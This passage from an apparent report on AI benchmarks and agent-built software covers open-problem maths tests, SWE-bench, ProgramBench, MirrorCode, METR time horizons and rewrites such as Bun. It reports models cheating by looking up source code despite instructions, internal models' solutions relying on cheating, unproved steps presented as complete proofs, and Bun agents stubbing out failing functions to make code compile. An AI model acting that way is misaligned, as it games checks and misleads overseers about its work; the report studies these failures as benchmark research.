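| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4% |

All four judges put Astra first, but their counts of the problems it had solved ranged from 9 to 15. The judge from OpenAI gave both OpenAI models their highest scores and every other model its lowest. It may have favoured its own family's way of writing, or it may have been better at finding mistakes in the weaker models' answers. Only an independent check of the answers could settle this.

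The judges also graded unfinished work, which Lean cannot do. They found a complete solution or a substantial partial result in about 84% of their reviews of Astra's answers. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 reached more than 70%, although they solved far fewer problems. Answers usually fell short because a step was unproved, or because the model had checked a pattern in finitely many cases and assumed it held in all of them. Models often presented such work as a complete solution. This is a particular risk with AI judges, which may miss the gap and count the problem as solved.

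### Low scores and famous solutions

GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of Bloom's conjectures in the same autumn that AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The benchmark results are compatible with the famous solutions because the conditions were very different.

Bloom's conjectures were unusually hard. They had no known proofs, and experts had worked on most of them for decades. By comparison, the same model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also solved seven of the ten problems in the October round of First Proof, all of which had fairly short human proofs.

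Even a low success rate can produce many announcements. A model that solves 3% of the problems it tries will solve about 120 if a company gives it 4,000. Readers who hear only about the 120 may conclude that it can solve almost anything. OpenAI described its ten August results as a selection, whereas a benchmark score covers every problem on the list, including those the model failed to solve.

Budgets differ even more. At public prices, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about $6.5 million of computing, more than 20,000 times the $300 that *FrontierMath Erdős* allows for each conjecture. Benchmarks also rule out human help, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months before it proved the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder notes that Alpöge used unreleased internal Claude models.

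*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much unreleased systems matter. Released and unreleased systems were both tried on qtBench, a set of 29 open problems that mostly ask what the coefficients of certain polynomials count. In a solved example, the polynomial is 1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³. Its coefficients count the five staircase paths across a three-by-three grid that never go below the diagonal, grouped by how many whole squares lie between the path and the diagonal. One path encloses no squares, two enclose one, one encloses two and one encloses three.

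The public version of GPT-6 Astra, given two hours per problem, solved none of the 29. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21, and Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of them genuine. At least four of the others relied on some form of cheating. OpenAI's staff ran the internal models with their own software, so the better results may not come from the models alone. Still, a test of public models can underestimate what a company can already do.

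### How much the problems matter

Most of the conjectures in OEIS Open have probably received little attention. Sun alone proposed 37% of them, and for nearly half of them the encyclopedia lists no links or references about the underlying sequence. A score of 30% therefore shows that models can resolve research conjectures cheaply, but not that they can resolve conjectures that specialists have tried hard to prove.

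*FrontierMath Erdős* is stronger evidence on that point, although a famous problem isn't necessarily a hard one. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which one survey of Erdős's problems called among the most tantalizing in its field. Bloom calls Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts, in two ways, how many times certain links occur across all possible orderings of a network's points. If some tree is missing from the network, the two totals contradict each other. Mathematicians had proved many special cases of the conjecture without finding this proof.

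Solving a conjecture can also require less originality than its reputation suggests. In July, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that building new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Lean accepts both kinds of proof, so no benchmark can distinguish them automatically. Experts have to read each solution and compare it with earlier work, and they have only begun to do this for Astra's five Erdős solutions.

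### When the answers become public

Open problems protect a benchmark from contamination only until somebody publishes a solution. Wang and colleagues have already published solutions to some of HorizonMath's unsolved problems in their paper. A model's failure on such problems still reveals a clear weakness, because the answers are public.

Published solutions have not contaminated the scores so far on OEIS Open and *FrontierMath Erdős*, because the models that Adamczewski tested were trained on data from before Tsoukalas and colleagues published their solutions. For the Erdős conjectures, the latest published training cutoff of any tested model was June 2026, earlier than any of the solutions.

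For later models, Epoch AI proposes to drop every problem solved before a model's training data ended and to compare all models on the rest. This prevents recall but makes the comparison unfair to earlier models. Suppose a model trained on data up to November 2026 attempts the 51 conjectures that were still open at the end of October. That set excludes both conjectures that Astra resolved in the benchmark run, so Astra scores zero on it. The new model would beat Astra by resolving just one, even if it could not have resolved either of Astra's two without having seen the answers. Its score would also be hard to compare with Astra's original 3%, because the remaining conjectures are probably harder than those resolved first. A fairer comparison would give both models a new set of open problems chosen by the same standard.

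## Benchmarks that ask for a whole program

Unlike open problems, most programming tasks already have a published answer, because researchers usually build them from public code. For several years the standard tasks were also small, typically a single fix to a large human-written program. By 2026 such tests revealed little about the best models, and researchers had begun asking models for whole programs instead.

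### How the small tests wore out

The best known of the small tests is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its designers collected bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the fixes the projects' programmers had made. A model reads a report and the unfixed code, then writes its own fix, which has to pass tests the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and the rest check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used in most of their announcements.

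Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

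Most of these faults caused correct repairs to fail. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. Another task's description covered one bug, but its tests checked the repair of three. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model.

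Models already knew some of the tasks and their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies. Each could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same.

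OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. If that figure is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these are too easy because their tests don't check the whole requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

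Both benchmarks reused tests that programmers had written to check a single change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. Such tests can depend on details that only the participants knew. A benchmark of complete programs can avoid this by checking only what a program does when it runs.

### Rebuilding a program without its code

In a reimplementation task, an agent receives a working program that it can run but not read, and the program's user documentation. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 of these tasks, based on open-source programs that range from small utilities to FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and SQLite, a widely used database.

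One of the 200 is jq, which extracts data from files in a common format called JSON. The task goes as follows:

1. An agent compiles jq from its public source code, which produces a file that a computer can run.
2. The agent studies the program and its source code, and writes tests that record what jq does with particular inputs. For example, if someone asks for the `year` in `{"year": 2024}`, jq prints 2024. If someone asks for the `month`, which isn't there, it prints `null`.
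3. The researchers discard any test that the original program does not pass every time, or that a dummy program can pass.
4. A different agent, the one taking the test, gets the runnable file and the documentation in a sealed container with no internet access. It tries out jq on inputs of its own choosing and works out the rules.
5. This agent writes a new program in any language it likes and decides when to submit it.
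6. The researchers run the hidden tests on the new program. The task counts as solved only if the program passes all of them.

The original program defines the correct behaviour in every case, so the test writers do not need to guess what a user would have wanted. Their tests can still miss some of that behaviour. They run about 82% of the lines in jq's source code, roughly as many as the tests jq's developers wrote, but only 47% of the lines in FFmpeg's.

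The tests are held out, meaning that the agent writing the program never sees them. Otherwise, the agent could write a look-up table, which stores the expected answers and follows no general rule. A program that stored the answers to the four leap-year tests described earlier would pass all four but fail a held-out test for 2028.

Yang and colleagues cut off internet access because agents had used it to cheat. In a separate trial, they gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each attempt, and a majority flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. In most of the flagged attempts, the model had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so detecting cheating afterwards would not have been a dependable alternative to cutting off access.

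A model in a sealed container can still recall code from its training data. Yang and colleagues tested for this by having models write in a different language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%. The Claude models may have been relying on remembered code, or the new language may have suited them less well. The GPT models' higher scores suggest that they had not gained much from recall.

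### ProgramBench's first results

None of the nine models solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, with programs that passed at least 95% of the tests on six tasks (3%). The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Average calls to the model per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
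| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

The models mostly struggled with the same programs. They did best on simple command-line utilities and badly on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

The score of zero ended on 12 May, six days after the paper's date, when one of its authors announced the first solution (Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*). GPT-5.5 had solved the same task at two settings for how long it reasons, once in C and once in Python. That is one task in 200, or 0.5%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench*, a record of 15 runs by 12 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated, which means that scores still have plenty of room to rise.

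### MirrorCode

A few weeks before ProgramBench appeared, a similar benchmark had given a much more favourable impression of AI's coding ability. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported on 10 April that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The full version, introduced in June in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression.

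MirrorCode also gives the agent a program to run and its documentation, but adds a large set of example tests. The agent can check its program against these any number of times. On average, 34% of the tests are held out, so a look-up table built from the visible examples would fail. A program passes a test only if its output, including any error messages, matches the original program's character for character.

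An agent might also submit a "new" program that secretly runs the original. To prevent this, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate container without the original and runs the tests there. The agent can't access the scoring software either. Epoch AI told agents to cheat in any way they could, and none succeeded against the current version.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives gotree as its main example of what AI can do. Gotree is a set of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees, written in about 16,000 lines of the language Go. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command that handles dates. This is a failure under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

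Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Progress on easier programs had been fast. Import AI (2026) reported in July that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

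Epoch AI has since made its public ranking harder by dropping the smallest programs. Models now rebuild 15 medium and large programs, usually once in Go and once in Ada, a language with much less public code to learn from. Each attempt can last seven days and use 10 billion tokens. Scores in this ranking are therefore not comparable with the earlier 56%.

The target programs are open source, and models have probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI screened the models for signs that they had memorized the code. The models rebuilt several programs for which they showed no such signs and failed on some for which they did, so memorization was probably not the main reason for their success, though it may have helped. Epoch AI keeps three of the programs private, which offers some protection against memorization in future comparisons.

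### Why the two benchmarks seemed to disagree

Opus 4.7 almost completely rebuilt a 16,000-line program on MirrorCode but solved none of the tasks on ProgramBench, where half the programs have fewer than 8,635 lines. The two benchmarks' conditions differed in several ways.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| Requirement for a solution | All tests passed | All tests passed |
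| Programming language | The agent's choice | Assigned |
| Limit on each attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 7 days and 10 billion tokens (current ranking) |
| Cost of an attempt by Opus 4.7 | $3.81 on average | $251 for gotree |

Both benchmarks formally require a perfect score, which is difficult when there are hundreds of tests. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program. A rebuilt program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would have a 46% chance of passing all 770. Much of the apparent disagreement came from comparing ProgramBench's count of perfect programs with a MirrorCode example that was one test short of perfect. This does not explain all of it, because even with a pass mark of 95%, Opus 4.7 would have solved only 3% of the ProgramBench tasks.

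Size explains some of the failures. FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, far more than gotree. But ProgramBench also includes much smaller programs, one with only 212 lines, and in May the nine models solved none of those either.

The amount of effort probably matters more. Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench task. Agents on ProgramBench submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of attempts, so the time limit rarely stopped them. GPT-5.4 typically submitted its program after just 17 commands.

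The visible tests may explain why agents kept working on MirrorCode. If an agent runs them and 300 fail, the failures show that the program is unfinished and where to look. On ProgramBench, an agent can compare its program with the original, but it must choose the test inputs itself. If it never tries an empty file, it will miss any error in how its program handles one. Testing agents on the same programs under both sets of rules would show how much of the difference comes from this feedback.

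Faults in the tests could also lower ProgramBench's scores, since a single bad test can prevent a perfect result. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that the original benchmark has duplicated tests, opportunities to cheat, and problems with its containers and fairness. It provides a revised set of 50 tasks. Vetto has an interest in promoting its own version. Yang and colleagues had checked whether any tests used a command missing from the documentation, the most obvious kind of unfairness, and found none.

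### Measuring tasks by human working time

The number of lines in a program is a poor guide to how hard the program is to write. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time.

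METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model several attempts at the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to the formula

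*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *k* that best fit each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and the chance of success is 1/2.

Suppose two people finish a task, one in 1 hour and the other in 4. METR takes the geometric mean of successful times, here the square root of 1 × 4, so this counts as a 2-hour task. A model with a 2-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing it. If *k* is 1, the same model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, since 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8, and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task.

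A horizon of 2 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among 2-hour tasks and is not 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

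The horizons have grown quickly:

| Model | METR published its estimate | Human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The latest figure comes from a news report in The Information, summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

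METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which multiplies it by about 3.6 in a year. According to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year.

### How far to trust the time horizon

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. If the times are systematically too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed attempts, so a task that half the people fail can look quicker than it is. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler did not test whether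 METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore does not show that each doubling required the same improvement.

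METR's measurements have been weak on long tasks because it had few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

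The most disputed question is how well the horizon predicts performance in ordinary jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically. METR warns that agents do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result. It also compares its human testers to new employees, who take longer than someone familiar with the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could do at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. But Naam's projections convert scores on a different index into METR's units, which may explain part of the gap.

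METR's update provides more direct evidence of a gap. Models had to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies to tasks with a clear right answer, of which reimplementation is an unusually clear example.

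This helps to explain how Opus 4.7 could rebuild gotree when METR had put its predecessor's horizon at 12 hours. The figure of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree was an estimate, not a measurement of people doing the work. Even if the shortest estimate, 80 working hours, is right, the formula with *k* = 1 gives a model with a 12-hour horizon about a 13% chance of success. A model can nearly succeed at one long task that suits AI well and still have a much shorter average horizon.

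### What copying leaves out

An agent that rebuilds gotree doesn't have to decide what the program should do, because someone else already chose its commands, worked out what biologists needed and settled the awkward cases. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what the customer wants. The program is always available and its behavior doesn't change, whereas real users often can't say what they want until they have tried something, and two of them may want different things.

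In a reimplementation task, an agent unsure whether to count 1500 as a leap year can find out by entering the year into the original program. Marcus's challenge to build reliable software from a plain-language description is harder in this respect, because the agent would first have to notice that the question arises.

The scores also don't measure how easily somebody could maintain the new program. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The models wrote far fewer functions (the named blocks into which programmers divide their code), and the functions were longer. Shorter code can be better, and some of these programs were short because they lacked features, but a few long files can be hard for other programmers to understand and change. ProgramBench leaves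 every design decision to the agent, yet a tangled program gets the same score as a well-organised one if both produce the same output. The score also doesn't reflect speed or memory use, so a copy that takes an hour to do a one-second job could pass if the test allows it to finish.

Newer models still struggle with work that has no reference program. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These tasks differ from reimplementing a program in too many ways to identify which missing ability caused the models to fall short.

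Researchers could test maintainability more directly by asking a second programmer, human or AI, to add the same new command to the finished copy and to the original, and comparing how long each takes. Held-out tests could check that the new command works and that the old ones still do.

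## Large programs written or rewritten by agents

Accounts of real projects can show what benchmarks leave out, such as how people decide that a program is good enough to release and how its faults affect them afterwards. The table gives the developers' own figures for five large programs written mostly or entirely by agents.

| Program | New or rewritten | Lines of code | Time | AI cost | People |
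|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | New | 100,000 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher |
| FastRender, a web browser (Cursor) | New | Over 1 million | 1 week | Trillions of tokens | One engineer |
| An unnamed product (OpenAI) | New | About 1 million | 5 months | – | Three engineers, later seven |
| Bun, which runs JavaScript programs | Rewritten | About 1 million | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer |
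| Copilot runtime (GitHub) | Rewritten | Over 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | One lead engineer, with help from colleagues |

The projects with a listed price cost between 15 and 20 cents a line, excluding salaries. All five are case reports, and the companies behind them sell AI coding tools. These companies have little reason to write at length about a failed project, so the table can't show how often projects like these succeed.

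### A compiler that mostly works

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can carry out. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. No person or agent assigned the tasks. Each copy ran in an endless loop in which it picked a task, claimed it by saving a small text file that the other copies could see, did the work and added the result to the shared code.

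Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents that follow a faulty test solve the wrong problem. At first each agent could work on a different failing test. This broke down when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference:

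1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault must lie in files outside that selection.
3. If it doesn't work, the script gives some of the selected files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down where the fault is.
4. Each agent gets a different selection, so the agents find and fix different bugs.

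The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program.

Carlini also listed the compiler's flaws. On ordinary PC processors, GCC still had to compile the code that starts the computer, because the new compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. GCC also supplied the assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Even with every optimization on, the new compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC with every optimization off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

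InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) has a fair title. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he built the tests, gave some agents special roles such as removing duplicated code, and worked out how to use GCC when the agents got stuck. He calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but the source code of several C compilers is public, and Claude had very likely seen some of it in training.

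Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important, and that translating existing software is becoming a job for AI.

### A browser that was hard to judge

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had announced a bigger and less thoroughly documented experiment in January. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on a single project. One result was the browser FastRender. Planning agents divided the work into tasks, other agents carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether the project was finished. *FastRender*, notes on an interview with Lin, reports that the number of agents peaked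 at 2,000 and that they ran for a week without human intervention.

The browser ran, and Willison (2026) mentions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that he tried it and published screenshots. But programmers who looked at the code objected to the description "from scratch", because FastRender used existing libraries for two central jobs, reading HTML and arranging a page's contents on the screen. Others asked whether Cursor had run the Web Platform Tests, a public set of tests that browser makers use to check that their products follow the same standards. A pass rate on those tests would have been much better evidence than a million lines of code, many of which could be duplicated or unused.

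### Eleven days to translate Bun

Bun lets people run JavaScript programs outside a browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves when a program has finished with it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and it may crash if they release the same memory twice. Bun had many such bugs, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most of them.

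Sumner estimated that translating Bun by hand would take three engineers about a year, and such estimates tend to be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite expected to take nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the new one then needs too.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner had early access to Claude Fable 5. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the work, which he finished on 14 May:

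1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long Bun needs to keep each piece of data in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes and another made the corrections.
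4. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the code from compiling.
5. They worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The reviewing agents saw only the new code and the instruction to assume that it was wrong. They were not shown the writing agent's reasoning, which might have persuaded them that the code was right. In one case they noticed that the code, which had compiled without errors, would make Bun release memory while another library was still using it, and then release it again.

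Sumner wrote none of the Rust by hand. He watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some agents ran commands that undid other agents' work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents removed errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours.

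### What Bun's tests missed

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and checked Bun from the outside, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) gives a pass rate of 99.8%, while Sumner gives 100%.

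The port still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an assertion is a command that checks that something is true while a program runs. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertions runs in every version of the program. In Rust, the code inside the kind of assertion that the agents chose runs only in the versions that developers use for testing. One assertion also added a file to a list, so the Rust program did this in testing but not in the released version. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while its author edits the code sometimes failed in the released version.

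Another fault came from a placeholder number that an agent put in and never replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The old program also had many faults. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one doesn't have. When he had Bun package the same project 2,000 times, the old version's memory use climbed to 6,745 megabytes, while the new version's levelled off at about 609. Some of the improvement came from work the team did after the port, but they had tried to fix the leaks in Zig and had not been confident enough in the result to use it.

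Rust can't prevent every memory error, because programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler can't check. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* reports a count of 13,365 unsafe blocks in the port and calls the project a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. By Sumner's figures, these blocks contain about 4% of the code, and 78% of them are a single line, which typically connects Bun to a C or C++ library. The kind of memory errors that the port was supposed to eliminate can still start in these blocks.

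By July the team had acted on the findings of eleven security reviews, all done by Anthropic's AI tool. It had also run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on 100 billion unusual inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. An outside audit would be more persuasive. Anthropic had built its coding agent, Claude Code, on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" the change. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which is independent evidence that people were using the new version.

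### Replacing Copilot's runtime piece by piece

GitHub's Copilot runtime manages the sessions of Copilot's agents, sends requests to AI models and runs the agents' tools. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, describes moving the runtime from TypeScript to Rust. Sumner had translated Bun all at once to avoid the temporary code that a gradual rewrite needs to join the old and new parts. Toub accepted the need for such code and replaced one component at a time.

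The new code went in through 128 pull requests, which are sets of changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) notes that the existing tests of the complete system ran against the replacement code throughout. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). If a release had a new fault, the developers could start with the few components they had just replaced, whereas Sumner had a million new lines to search.

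Toub estimated that before agents, the job would have taken a whole team a year or two. He estimated that he worked on it for about three weeks in total, spread over the three and a half months. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times as fast as the old one when it runs as a separate program, and faster still when developers build it into their own programs.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. No human read all 800,000 lines. At five seconds a line, reading them would take one person about 28 working weeks, twice as long as the whole project took. GitHub therefore relied heavily on tests to check the code, as Sumner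 did.

### Why rewriting is easier to check

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as the specification, as it does in a reimplementation benchmark. Developers of a new program often have to discover by trial and error which features it should have. A port skips that work, so even a flawless one would not meet Marcus's challenge, which starts from a plain-language description.

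OpenAI's unnamed product is the only one of the five that had neither an old version to copy nor a public standard to follow. *Harness Engineering*, a summary of the company's account, says that the engineers wrote no code by hand, but specified what they wanted and built the environment and feedback in which the agents worked. They spent between 15 and 35 months of combined working time producing a million lines, while Sumner spent 11 days on about as many. Part of the gap may come from the models, since OpenAI used GPT-5, which is much older than Fable 5. But deciding what to build probably accounts for much of it, even though OpenAI estimated that agents had cut the development time by 90%.

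The compiler falls in between. It was a new program, but the agents didn't have to decide what C code means, and they could use GCC to find the right behaviour whenever they needed it.

In another respect, a port is easier than the reimplementation tasks in ProgramBench and MirrorCode, because the agents can read the original source code and see all the tests. But the old program may do something useful that no test covers, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss this kind of behaviour.

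Developers can look for such gaps before they rely on the tests. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on the same inputs, including unusual ones it generates itself. It also plants defects to check that the tests catch them. If the tests caught 90 of 100 planted defects, a developer should expect them to miss some real ones too. The add-on labels its results "proven", "partly proven" or "not proven", but even "proven" only means that the comparison found no differences.

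Many old programs have poor tests and nobody left who understands them, so Bun and Copilot may be unusually favourable cases. Microsoft once advertised a job with the goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in one month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that AI would let a few engineers modernize a code base of several million lines within months. Sumner has since worked faster than Microsoft's goal, but he had more than 60,000 tests and knew the original program. Van Deursen's warning still applies to a bank with a forty-year-old payment system that lacks good tests and that nobody there understands.

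### Would a maintainer accept the code?

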